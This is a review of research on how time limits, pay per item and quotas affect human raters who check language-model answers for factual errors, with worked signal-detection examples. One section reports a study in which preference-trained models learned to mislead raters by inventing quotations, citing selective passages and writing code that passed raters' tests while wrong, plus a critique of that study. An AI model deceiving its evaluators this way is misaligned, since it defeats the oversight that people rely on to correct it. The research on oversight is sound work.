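# Time budgets and effort incentives for human raters checking model factuality

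## How raters check an answer and how their mistakes are counted

Some of what language models state in their answers is false. To find out how much, AI companies and academic researchers pay people, called raters, to read the answers and judge whether they are correct. An item is whatever a rater judges at one time, such as a whole answer, a section or a single claim. Because human checking is slow and expensive, much of the scoring is done by automatic judges, which are programs, usually language models themselves, that score answers in a person's place. These judges must themselves be tested, usually by comparing their verdicts with human ones. A human verdict that serves as the truth in such a test is called a gold label.

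Raters miss errors, many of which later reviewers confirm. If a rater passes a false claim that an automatic judge catches, the test counts the judge's correct verdict as a mistake. There are three obvious ways to encourage raters to take more care. A longer time budget increases the time a rater may spend, or gets paid for, on each item. An accuracy bonus gives extra pay for a correct verdict, and would replace throughput pay, which rewards finishing more items. A written justification requires the rater to submit a reason, quotation, source or correction with the verdict. What any of these could change depends on where in the checking process raters miss errors.

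### One check, step by step

Fact-checking research usually divides a check into three stages. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists them as detecting the claim, verifying it against evidence and determining a verdict. For a rater checking a model's answer, these stages break down into six steps: reading the answer, picking out the claims that can be checked, choosing which to look up, searching, comparing the claims with the evidence, and giving a verdict. Suppose the answer is a short biography of Marie Curie that says she was born in Warsaw in 1867, moved to Paris in 1891, and won the Nobel Prize in physics in 1903 and in chemistry in 1910. Everything is right except the last date, which should be 1911.

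A hurried rater may miss errors that don't stand out on a first reading. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) warn that people comparing fact-heavy answers can easily miss a single false statement and judge by the quality of the writing instead. They planted factual errors in one of each pair of long answers and asked three people which answer was better. Excluding ties, which made up 18% of the verdicts, the people chose the answer without planted errors 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Choosing the better of two answers differs from marking each claim true or false, so this figure is only a rough guide to how many errors a rater would flag.

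Picking out an answer's claims is nearly mechanical for dates and places, but noticing what the answer leaves out is much harder, because no sentence in the text corresponds to an omission. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 online workers one chain each of model-written reasoning about a moral situation in a picture, and asked whether it contained a factual or logical error. Workers flagged 69% of the chains with a planted contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step.

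Next the rater decides what to look up. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, had 12 regular users of language models think aloud while reading long model answers and marking whatever seemed doubtful. Readers were suspicious of exact dates, numbers and names, and were willing to search for them because a search would settle the doubt quickly. When they doubted a whole passage, they rarely tried to verify every claim in it. Instead they asked the model to regenerate or summarise the passage, consulted another model, or gave up on it. They also let some doubts go when the point seemed minor or troublesome to settle. These were young volunteers who didn't have to deliver verdicts, but a rater on a short time budget has the same reasons to skip claims that take longer to check. Such a rater would probably search for one date in the Curie answer, maybe two.

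How often people search at all is easier to measure, because software can log it. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave lay participants eight hard medical questions, each with a model's answer, and put a search panel on the same screen. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants who saw the answers without a confidence display ran a web search on about a third of the questions and accepted about half of the wrong answers. Afterwards, they reported relying on their own internet search for roughly half the questions, which is more than the logs show, though some may have searched in another window.

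A search helps only if the rater compares the results closely with the answer. A rater who searches for "Marie Curie Nobel Prize" will quickly see that she won two, in physics and chemistry, and may mark both sentences correct without reading the date 1911 on the results page. Searching for each of the four dates separately makes this mistake less likely but takes about four times as long. Haste doesn't explain every failure at this step. One participant in the medical experiment reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right. A task is effort-responsive if more effort produces better work. When the rater lacks the knowledge to interpret the search results, extra time or pay may help very little.

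A rater can partly notice an error and still not count it in the final verdict. Under the usual rule, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful to its source. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether human labels follow that rule. They took four collections of machine-written summaries, each summary with one overall human verdict, and had five language models judge every sentence separately. They then combined the sentence verdicts by taking either the minimum, under which one bad sentence fails the summary, or the mean, under which a mostly correct summary still scores well. The mean tracked the human verdicts better than the minimum for all five models on two of the collections, and for three of the five on the other two. Errors in the sentence verdicts could produce the same pattern, because they hurt the minimum more than the mean, but Zhang and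 colleagues labelled 492 sentences by hand and confirmed that the models' error rates were too low to explain it. People asked for one overall verdict seem to have given partial credit to summaries that were mostly correct.

If gold labels include partial credit, an automatic judge that also gives partial credit will agree with them more often than a stricter and better judge. The raters in these collections had the source document in front of them. Raters who must first find the evidence have, if anything, more reason to settle for an overall impression.

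### Two ways to be wrong

A rater who passes a false statement as correct has missed an error, and one who flags a correct statement as wrong has raised a false alarm. The detection rate is the share of false statements that the rater flags, so a rater with a detection rate of 60% misses the other 40%. The false alarm rate is the share of *correct* statements that the rater flags. Because the two rates have different denominators, neither can be calculated from the other.

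Papers use different, sometimes opposite, terms for missed errors and false alarms. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) study people who review figures that an AI system has supposedly extracted from company reports, and they call a missed error "undercorrection" and a false alarm "overcorrection". Park and colleagues use "false positive" for a flag on a clean chain, which is a false alarm. In a dataset that codes supported statements as 1 and unsupported ones as 0, as Zhang and colleagues do, a false positive is instead a missed error. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses "false alarm rate" for the probability that a person accepts incorrect AI advice, which is also a missed error. Comparing numbers from two papers therefore requires checking which event each number refers to.

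Raters can also catch more errors by flagging claims more readily. Suppose each claim arouses some suspicion in the rater, who flags it if the suspicion exceeds a threshold. False claims arouse more suspicion on average than true ones, but the two groups overlap because some true claims sound odd and some false ones sound ordinary. A rater who lowers the threshold will therefore flag more false claims, but also more true ones. A change in how readily a rater flags claims, without a change in the ability to tell true from false, is called a criterion shift.

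Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks of this kind, separates the two. Its measure of ability is written d' and pronounced "d-prime". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines it as the distance between the two distributions of evidence, in units of their spread. In terms of a rater's two rates:

d' = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1.64 for 5%. A rater who flags the same share of true claims as false ones has a d' of 0, however large that share is. In the medical experiment, participants who saw plain answers rejected about half of the wrong ones and about 18% of the right ones, which gives a d' of a little under 1.

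### Three raters and 1,000 claims

Take 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false, and three raters who each judge all of them.

| Rater | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Missed errors | False alarms | Wrong labels | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 40 | 45 | 85 | 1.9 |
| B | 75% | 5% | 25 | 45 | 70 | 2.3 |
| C | 75% | 10% | 25 | 90 | 115 | 2.0 |

B is simply better than A. C finds exactly as many errors as B, so a study that reported only detection rates would rank the two as equals. Yet C can hardly tell true claims from false ones any better than A can. If A kept the same ability and just lowered the threshold until false alarms reached 10%, A's detection rate would rise to about 73%, so nearly all of C's apparent advantage over A is a criterion shift. C also produces more wrong labels than A, because there are nine true claims for every false one. Five extra points of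 false alarms add 45 wrong labels on 900 true claims, while fifteen extra points of detection remove only 15 on 100 false ones.

Counting wrong labels can mislead, because a rater who flags nothing gets only 100 wrong, fewer than C. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the standard rule for setting the threshold, which depends on how common errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is. With nine true claims to every false one and both kinds of mistake equally bad, a rater should flag a claim only when the evidence favours "false" by at least nine to one. If A followed that rule, the wrong labels would fall from 85 to about 74, but the detection rate would also fall, from 60% to about 42%. Few people who commission fact-checking want that, because they usually think a missed error is worse than a false alarm. C's labels become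 preferable to A's once a missed error is more than three times as bad as a false alarm or, if the two are equally bad, once more than a quarter of the claims are false.

The overall share of claims that a rater flags is even less informative. Rater A flags 105 claims out of 1,000, close to the true figure of 100, but 45 of those flags are mistaken. A flawless automatic judge tested against A's labels would agree with only 57% of A's flags.

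A study of time, pay or justification therefore has to report both rates. The detection rate alone can't distinguish a more careful rater from a more suspicious one, and telling raters to be careful could plausibly produce either. Peh and colleagues make the same point about testing people who check AI-written work. If a test scores only the errors caught, suspicious people score higher, so the test should include true but surprising statements among the false ones. They also note that someone who catches all of a handful of planted errors has a detection rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds a half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors, so five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%, but a d' calculated from so few items is still unreliable.

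Studies that report results for both genuine and false items show that more caution need not mean more false alarms. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 people to rate the accuracy of chatbot answers on a five-point scale, half of them with a warning that the answers might contain inaccurate information. The warning lowered the average rating of grossly false answers from 2.56 to 2.30 and of subtly false ones from 3.29 to 3.13. Ratings of true answers barely changed, from 3.98 to 4.00. A pure criterion shift would have lowered those ratings too. In a task further from fact-checking, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that training raised analysts' d' for telling real from AI-generated images by 0.36, with no significant change in their threshold.

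### Confident answers

The best-known result on raters and tone comes from *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), which reports only one number per group. The researchers asked crowdworkers to mark several kinds of error in pairs of answers from the models of the day, and to check for factual errors using Wikipedia or Google. They paid a flat £0.60 per pair, so workers who skipped the searches earned more per hour. A hidden instruction to the model made some answers cautious and others assertive. The researchers then labelled a subset of the answers themselves, as a stand-in for expert judgement.

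In answers written with no instruction about tone, the crowdworkers marked 4.3% as factually wrong and the authors marked 20.3%. The figures were 2.2% and 24.6% for assertive answers, and 7.1% and 12.5% for cautious ones. These are shares of answers flagged, not detection rates, but they put a rough upper limit on the detection rate. Even if every crowdworker flag was correct, the crowdworkers found at most about a fifth of the errors in ordinary answers and about a tenth in assertive ones. The authors found fewer errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the crowdworkers flagged more. It looks much as if the crowdworkers' threshold for flagging an error shifted with the tone of the text, but confirming this would require false alarm rates.

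Another result from the same project does point to false alarms. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different question. The mismatch didn't make the statements any less true, and the instructions told raters to judge factuality regardless of the request, but raters still marked more factual errors in these answers. Their poor impression of the whole answer apparently affected how they judged its facts.

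Park and colleagues tested the same effect more recently. They reworded their chains of reasoning in a hedged, neutral or confident tone, and workers reported an error in 50.4%, 47.0% and 40.5% of them respectively. The direction matches the 2023 result. It is harder to say whether the workers became worse at spotting errors or just less inclined to report any, because the three figures seem to mix correct flags with false alarms. They average about 46%, close to the average over all the chains including the clean ones (48%) and well below the average over the flawed ones (58%). Workers reported an error in 15.5% of the clean chains.

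The task was also moral reasoning about pictures, with no fact to look up. When a rater does look up a claim, the search result should count for more than the tone of the sentence. Tone would then cause errors mostly on claims that nobody checks, and a shorter time budget leaves more claims unchecked.

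## What happens when raters get more or less time per item

If raters with less time leave more claims unchecked, giving them more time should reduce the number of errors they miss. It is hard to estimate by how much, because most studies recorded the time raters took without controlling how much they had.

### Allowed time and chosen time

An employer or researcher sets the time budget, but the rater decides how much of it to use. If a log of verdicts shows that raters who took a minute per item were right more often than raters who took 20 seconds, the extra time may have helped them. But careful people may also be both slower and more accurate, in which case giving hasty people a longer budget would change very little.

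Comparing a single rater's quick and slow verdicts removes that problem but introduces another, because hard items take longer. A rater might spend 20 seconds on each easy claim and get 90% right, then spend 60 seconds on each hard claim and get 60% right. The log would show that the slower verdicts were less accurate. But if a 20-second limit would have cut the rater's accuracy on the hard claims to 50%, the extra 40 seconds raised it by 10 percentage points.

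Assigning time limits at random deals with both problems because it spreads careful people and hard items evenly across the limits. If everyone works under one fixed limit, the results show how well people do with that much time, but not how they would do with more.

Most of the research on time comes from information retrieval, the study of search engines, where researchers pay people to judge whether documents are relevant to a query and then score search engines against those judgments. In *Time to judge relevance as an indicator of assessor error*, Smucker and Jethani (2012) examined whether the time a person takes can indicate mistakes. The relationship is not simple. In a doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, Maddalena let online workers take as long as they liked over each document, and the median time was about 13 seconds. Judgments that took roughly 5 to 25 seconds agreed best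 with existing reference labels, and both the fastest and the slowest agreed less well. The fastest workers may have been guessing. The slowest may have been distracted or stuck on a difficult document, but it's impossible to tell which from the log.

*The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior* (Rahbariasl, 2018) summarises earlier research in which eight students judged the kind of documents lawyers review before a trial. Their speeds ranged from 13 to 83 documents an hour. The students took longer and made more mistakes on documents they found difficult, but speed and accuracy had no detectable relationship. Eight people are too few to support a firm conclusion. Results from proofreading are more encouraging. Workers found 0.42 more typos for every extra minute they spent, though typos can be spotted just by reading the page, unlike most false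 dates.

### The case for a time limit

The best-known result on imposed time limits comes from *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016), which reported that limiting the time to judge a document improved the quality of the judgments, and that quality was highest at 25 to 30 seconds. The four experiments behind this result, which the thesis describes in detail, support a narrower conclusion.

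All four experiments used workers in the United States and India on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower. The researchers measured quality with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The main reference labels came from graduate students who had graded the same documents earlier on a four-point scale. The first experiment, the only one without a time limit, gave a kappa of 0.50 for American workers and 0.47 for Indian workers after pooling several people's judgments of each document.

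In the second experiment, each worker judged eight documents, two each at limits of 30, 15, 7 and 3 seconds. The document disappeared when the time ran out, but the worker could still answer afterwards. Among American workers the kappas were 0.43, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.39 in that order, and among Indian workers they were 0.40, 0.43, 0.36 and 0.35. Three seconds was plainly too short. The advantage of 15 seconds over 30 is much less certain, because everyone was given the limits in the same order, people tend to do worse on their first documents, and the difference was not statistically significant.

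The third experiment removed the problem of order by keeping one limit, either 15 or 30 seconds, for all eight documents. In the fourth, workers had to look at each document for a fixed time, from 6 to 50 seconds, and could not answer early. To keep the total cost equal, the researchers pooled more workers at the shorter times, from 25 at 6 seconds down to 3 at 50 seconds. Both experiments used the same topics as the first, so their results are easier to compare with it.

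| Time rule | Kappa, US workers | Kappa, Indian workers |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| At most 15 seconds | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| At most 30 seconds | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Exactly 6 seconds (25 workers pooled) | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Exactly 13.7 seconds (11 workers pooled) | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Exactly 30 seconds (5 workers pooled) | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Exactly 50 seconds (3 workers pooled) | 0.48 | 0.49 |

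Setting a maximum time had almost no effect. The thesis reports a clearer benefit from the 15-second maximum when it uses a second, yes-or-no set of reference labels. For American workers, it compares 0.28 without a limit to 0.38 with one. But 0.28 is close to the average for single workers in the first experiment (0.26), and the pooled figure was 0.34. For Indian workers, the pooled figures were 0.36 without a limit and 0.35 with one. Much of the reported benefit therefore seems to come from comparing single judgments with pooled ones.

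The largest improvement came from making people look for exactly 30 seconds, more than twice the 13 seconds the typical worker chose when free to choose. For most workers this "limit" was a minimum, so the result is at least as consistent with more time helping as with less time helping. In a comparison of the exact times with three workers at every setting, quality rose up to about 30 seconds and then levelled off.

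A maximum time could still help in some settings. Maddalena suggests that too much time leads to distraction and attracts lazy workers, and the slowest judgments in the first experiment were among the worst. An exact time also removes the incentive to rush, because a worker who has to wait 30 seconds anyway gains nothing by skimming.

The thesis does not describe randomly assigning workers to the different time rules, and the results are noisy. In the fourth experiment, American workers scored 0.60 at 21.5 seconds, 0.54 at 25 and 0.61 at 30, so the peak at 25 to 30 seconds is not much larger than the variation around it. Workers agreed most with one another at 50 seconds, the longest time tested.

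### A randomised test of 15, 30 and 60 seconds

Rahbariasl's own experiment is a better test of the effect of time. In a laboratory at the University of Waterloo, 48 people, nearly all students, each judged the relevance of 120 newspaper articles to six topics. Half of the articles were relevant. Everyone worked under limits of 15, 30 and 60 seconds per article, and a balanced random scheme determined the order of the limits and the topics paired with each. As in the earlier experiments, the article disappeared when the time ran out. For half of the sets of articles, participants saw a paragraph-long excerpt instead of the full article.

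| Limit | Time used | Relevant articles accepted | Irrelevant articles accepted | Accuracy | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 9.0 seconds | 68% | 30% | 70% | 1.12 |
| 30 seconds | 12.3 seconds | 64% | 26% | 70% | 1.19 |
| 60 seconds | 17.0 seconds | 64% | 23% | 72% | 1.29 |

With more time, people judged fewer irrelevant articles to be relevant. The share fell from 30% to 23%, a drop far too large to be chance. The share of relevant articles they judged relevant also fell slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. In all, they judged about 49% of the articles relevant under the shortest limit and about 44% under the longest. Rahbariasl concluded that time had little effect on quality, which is fair for overall accuracy, where the two-point difference could easily be chance.

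So people became stricter when they had more time, and this criterion shift explains some of the improvement on irrelevant articles. Some of it may also come from better judgment, since d' rose from 1.12 to 1.29, but the evidence for that rise is weaker (p = 0.08). The thesis describes the stricter judging as more "liberal" because its formula for the threshold lacks the usual minus sign.

How this applies to fact-checking depends on which mistakes in the two tasks correspond. In both, a rater in a hurry sees familiar words in the right place and says yes, meaning that the document fits the query or that the evidence supports the claim. On that reading, accepting an irrelevant article is like missing an error, and rejecting a relevant one is like raising a false alarm. Going from 15 to 60 seconds cut wrong acceptances from 30% to 23% but raised wrong rejections from 32% to 36%. This is only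 an analogy, because the raters didn't have to search for anything, and whether an article is about black bear attacks is more a matter of opinion than the year of a Nobel Prize.

The fact that people used little of the extra time probably matters more for model answers than the experiment's averages do. Quadrupling the limit from 15 to 60 seconds less than doubled the time they spent, and they ran over on only 39 of 1,920 judgments under the 60-second limit, compared with 344 under the 15-second limit. An experiment of this kind measures the effect of allowing people to take longer, which is also what an employer buys with a longer time budget. If people don't use the extra time, the effect will be small, however useful that time might have been.

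Extra time also seems to have helped more when there was more to read. With full articles, d' rose from 1.01 at 15 seconds to 1.27 at 60, while with excerpts it rose only from 1.24 to 1.31. Rahbariasl didn't test whether these two increases differ by more than chance, but the pattern makes sense, because someone who has already finished reading an excerpt has little use for another 30 seconds. A long model answer that makes dozens of claims is more like a full article than an excerpt.

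### Three minutes for a long passage

Judging documents for relevance is at best loosely similar to checking a model's answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied a closer task in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, where they asked people to judge whether model answers were correct. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict such ratings, and then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether this makes a model's answers more correct or only more convincing.

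One of their tasks used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages that average around 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Each rater saw a passage, a question, two possible answers, and the model's argument for the one it chose. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers hired the 35 raters, who were native English speakers, through the freelance site Upwork. Many were teachers, writers or editors. Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

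The other task was to judge whether a program solved a coding problem. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program, and could run it and write their own tests. They earned between $1, for a fully confident wrong verdict, and $9, for a fully confident correct one.

For each task, the raters judged a model's answers from before and after the preference training. In the question-answering task, the researchers tried two versions of that training, one based on people's verdicts on similar questions and one based on general preferences between chatbot answers.

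| Task | Limit | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on similar verdicts | 3 minutes | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Questions, trained on general preferences | 3 minutes | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs | 10 minutes | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

After the training, the share of wrong answers that raters caught fell from 59% to 35% in the first question-answering version, from 53% to 30% in the second, and from 70% to 52% in programming. In the first question-answering version, raters then made more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin between the two options.

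Raters missed many more errors after the training, even though they put in about as much effort as before and earned more for correct verdicts than for wrong ones. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer afterwards, averaging 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setup, made more mistakes after the training, so a few gullible people don't explain the result.

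Limited time partly explains how wrong answers got past the raters. The trained question-answering model often invented quotations and statistics, or picked lines from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer. A rater can expose an invented quotation by searching the passage for it, but this uses up part of the three minutes. Reading all 5,000 tokens at an ordinary speed would take about 15 minutes, so these raters could only skim and search. The trained programming model produced code that was harder to read, so raters relied more on running tests, and some wrong programs passed every test they wrote.

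The experiment can't show whether the raters needed more time, because no group had more than three minutes. Raters used all three, which suggests they would have used a fourth, but we don't know whether a fourth minute or even a tenth would have brought the detection rate back to 59%. The paper also gives no false alarm rate, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from raters being more willing to accept everything the trained model wrote.

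The closest comparison with unhurried raters comes from QuALITY itself. Its correct answers are those that most of the three to five people answering each question chose with no time limit. Wen and colleagues made each two-choice question by pairing that answer with the most popular wrong one. Even before the preference training, raters with three minutes disagreed with the untimed majority more than 40% of the time. That figure overstates the effect of time alone, because the untimed readers were different people, their answers were counted as a group, and they did not see a model's argument for one side.

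### What the critics found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's training code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that it cut the QuALITY passages so short that, in roughly 86 to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model that scored the answers wasn't given the passage. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to write convincing answers.

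The critics then repeated one of the two question-answering versions with a newer model, full passages and some other changes. This time the training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model with the shortened passages, accuracy barely rose above guessing.

This weakens the claim that ordinary preference training makes models misleading. It has much less bearing on the results for the raters, who had the passage, judged real answers under a time limit and accepted wrong ones at the rates in the table. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they withheld the passage from the scoring model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check a long source for every answer.

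Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part with human raters, so the acceptance rates still come from people judging two small models from 2023, with about seven billion parameters each. Current models' answers contain fewer crude fabrications, so raters should have fewer errors to find, but the remaining errors could well be harder to spot in three minutes.

### Saving time by giving raters less to read

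If reading the source takes most of the time, a shorter source might work as well as a longer budget. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this with 162 online participants, who checked answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three science news articles, such as the location of a study, the technology it used and its main finding. The researchers had replaced an average of 30% of the correct answers with plausible false ones. They randomly assigned participants to check the answers against the full article, the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, or an explanation written by a language model.

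Participants took 45.8 seconds per correctly judged answer with the full article, 33.0 with the paragraphs and 25.4 with the explanation. Their accuracy was 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%, respectively, and these differences were not statistically significant. On these numbers alone, the explanation seems worth using, since it cut the time by nearly half compared with the full article and lowered accuracy by about five points.

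But Irons and colleagues also report how often participants accepted an answer as correct. Since about 30% of the answers were wrong, the accuracy and acceptance figures together give an estimate of both kinds of mistake:

detection rate = 1/2 + (accuracy − acceptance rate) / (2 × 0.3)

The number of remaining rejections then gives the false alarm rate. The last three columns below come from this calculation, so they are approximate.

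| What participants checked against | Time per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% | 2.0 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% | 1.9 |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% | 2% | 1.8 |

With the explanations, participants caught only about 40% of the errors, compared with about 74% when they had the full article. Overall accuracy fell very little because they also raised almost no false alarms, and correct answers outnumbered wrong ones by more than two to one. The three values of d' are close together, so most of the difference between the groups looks like a criterion shift, towards flagging with the paragraphs and strongly towards accepting with the explanations. The shift towards accepting isn't surprising, since the researchers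 had asked the model to justify each answer, including the false ones. Sometimes it produced an objection instead, and they kept those objections in.

Irons and colleagues varied what people read, and checking time changed as a result, so these differences can't be attributed to time itself. The experiment does show that reductions in checking time can come with very different changes in missed errors. The paragraphs saved 13 seconds with no apparent loss of detection, while the explanations saved 20 seconds but people missed about twice as many errors as with the full article.

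For short answers, such as the study's location, accuracy was similar in all three groups. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than people with the explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with the paragraphs, but that difference was not statistically significant. A rater checking a summary may need evidence from several parts of a source, and a search program that picks three paragraphs can miss some of it.

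Rahbariasl's excerpts had a similar effect to the retrieved paragraphs. The excerpts cut judging time from 14.9 to 10.6 seconds per article, and accuracy was 72% with excerpts and 70% with full articles.

The general result was the same on a harder task. In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (Roitero, Wright and colleagues, 2025), 200 online workers rated statements by American politicians and other public figures on a six-point scale from true to "pants on fire". Half could open full web pages as evidence, and half could open summaries written by a language model. Both groups matched the professional fact-checkers' exact rating 31% of the time. The total hours work out to about 142 seconds per statement for workers with full pages and about 123 for workers with summaries.

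The full pages may have added so little because workers hardly used them. In both groups, about 85% opened nothing beyond the first link. Both groups also rated roughly three-quarters of the most blatantly false statements as truer than the fact-checkers had. More time would do little for workers like these unless they were also persuaded to open a second page.

### More time to think with a chatbot at hand

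Whether extra time helps people may depend on what they do first. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a set of documents of mixed reliability and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay recommending a decision. Some could use a chatbot from the start, others only in the last third of their time, and others not at all.

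In a study by Zhi and colleagues, people who started without a chatbot wrote much better essays with 30 minutes than with 10, and remembered more of the documents. People who had the chatbot from the start gained very little from the extra 20 minutes, but with only 10 minutes they wrote better essays than those who started without it. Participants rated their own critical thinking about the same in all groups, so they may not have noticed the effect. The researchers assigned chatbot access at random, so the comparisons within each time limit are more reliable than the comparison between the two limits.

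The result is a reason for some caution about longer budgets, although it comes from writing essays rather than checking them. A rater always starts with a model's answer on the screen, which is more like having the chatbot from the start than working alone. If that answer shapes how the rater reads the evidence, the rater may spend some of the extra time confirming what the model wrote. Raters might use the same time better if they looked up the main facts before reading the answer, but Zhi and colleagues didn't test this.

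### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have assigned time limits at random to people checking the facts in model answers. Rahbariasl randomised the limits, but for relevance judgments that took a few seconds each. Wen and colleagues had people judge model answers, but gave everyone the same limit for each task. Irons and colleagues randomised the evidence and let the time vary freely. Together, these results suggest that very short limits do harm and that extra time helps most when there is a lot to read. They are not enough to estimate how many more errors a rater would find with ten minutes per answer instead of three.

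The experiment would be fairly simple to design. Researchers would randomly assign raters to, say, 2, 5 or 15 minutes per answer, allow them to search the web, and report the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the time raters actually used. The experiment would probably also need a group required to spend a minimum time on each answer, since people in the existing studies often left much of a longer limit unused. The exact times in Maddalena's fourth experiment also had more effect than the maximum times in the third.

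The main practical difficulty is getting enough errors to compare the groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of errors raters catch, each group would need to judge about 350 false claims. If one claim in ten is false, each group would need to judge about 3,500 claims in total, and even more because one rater's verdicts tend to resemble each other. Planting errors in the answers would reduce the total, but planted errors may be easier or harder to find than those models make themselves.

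## Pay per item, quotas and task timers in commercial rating work

People in the experiments on time limits often stopped well before their time ran out. Many commercial raters have another reason to stop early, because they lose money by taking longer.

### What a careful check costs the rater

Suppose a company pays raters $1 per item. A rater who spends three minutes on each item earns $20 an hour, while one who spends six minutes earns $10, whether or not the extra time turns up any errors.

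When pay depends on the parts of a job that an employer can measure well, workers put more effort into those parts and less into the rest. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out this theory in 1991. One of their examples was teachers, who have a reason to neglect whatever the tests leave out if their pay depends on test scores. In rating work, software can count finished items, but nobody notices a missed error unless someone checks the item again. Pay per item therefore draws effort away from finding errors. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a flat wage can work better when an employer can't measure an important part of the job, because workers then don't lose pay by spending time on it.

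A rater in a hurry will probably let doubtful claims through, because a claim can be passed without any evidence, while flagging one usually takes a search. That would add missed errors rather than false alarms. The theory doesn't predict which mistakes will increase, but this reasoning fits the Waterloo experiment, where people accepted more articles under the shortest limit.

Companies can discourage rushing by refusing to pay for bad work, but rejecting single items barely reduces the incentive to rush. Suppose a job pays $1 per item and one item in ten contains an error. A rater who spends three minutes per item misses 40% of the errors, and one who spends six minutes misses 20%. Missed errors therefore make 4% of the first rater's verdicts wrong and 2% of the second's. Even if the company rechecked every item and withheld pay for every missed error, the faster rater would earn $19.20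 an hour and the slower one $9.80.

Losing access to the work is a much bigger threat. Even so, a fast rater who works for three months and is then suspended for three earns as much over the half-year as a slow rater who works throughout, in half the hours. Few people who need the money for rent could go three months without it, so the fear of suspension may matter more than this calculation suggests. But that fear encourages care only if raters expect the company to suspend them for mistakes, and it discourages care if they expect to be suspended for slowness.

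### Hourly pay with a timer

Paying by the hour removes the penalty for careful work only if the company doesn't also limit the time. The table shows what a rater would earn under five sets of terms, each of which pays $15 an hour at five minutes per item.

| Terms | Hourly earnings at 5 minutes per item | Hourly earnings at 10 minutes per item |
|---|---|---|
| $1.25 per item | $15 | $7.50 |
| $15 an hour, no target | $15 | $15 |
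| $15 an hour, but no pay beyond 5 minutes per item | $15 | $7.50 |
| $15 an hour, but items expire unpaid after 5 minutes | $15 | $0 |
| $15 an hour, with a quota of 12 items an hour | $15 | $15, until the company drops the rater |

Workers have described versions of the last three. The largest collection of their accounts is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Alphabet Workers Union (part of the Communications Workers of America) and the advocacy group TechEquity. One interviewee reviewed videos for Telus, a company that supplies raters to Google and others. This worker believed that Telus paid only for the estimated time, so a ten-minute review of a long video with a five-minute estimate earned five minutes' pay. At the $14 an hour that other Telus workers reported, that is $1.17 for the task, or $7 an hour.

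A former worker for the platform Outlier said that on some projects, anyone who spent more than the one-hour maximum on a task lost the task and the whole hour's pay. A limit like this is harsher than pay per item because a rater who checks for a minute too long can lose the pay for all the earlier work, so a sensible rater would stop well before the limit.

Companies can enforce quotas without tying pay to speed. According to a worker for Digitive, a subcontractor on Google projects, the person in charge of the rating work told a meeting, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". The threat arose because the company was still competing with other suppliers for the project.

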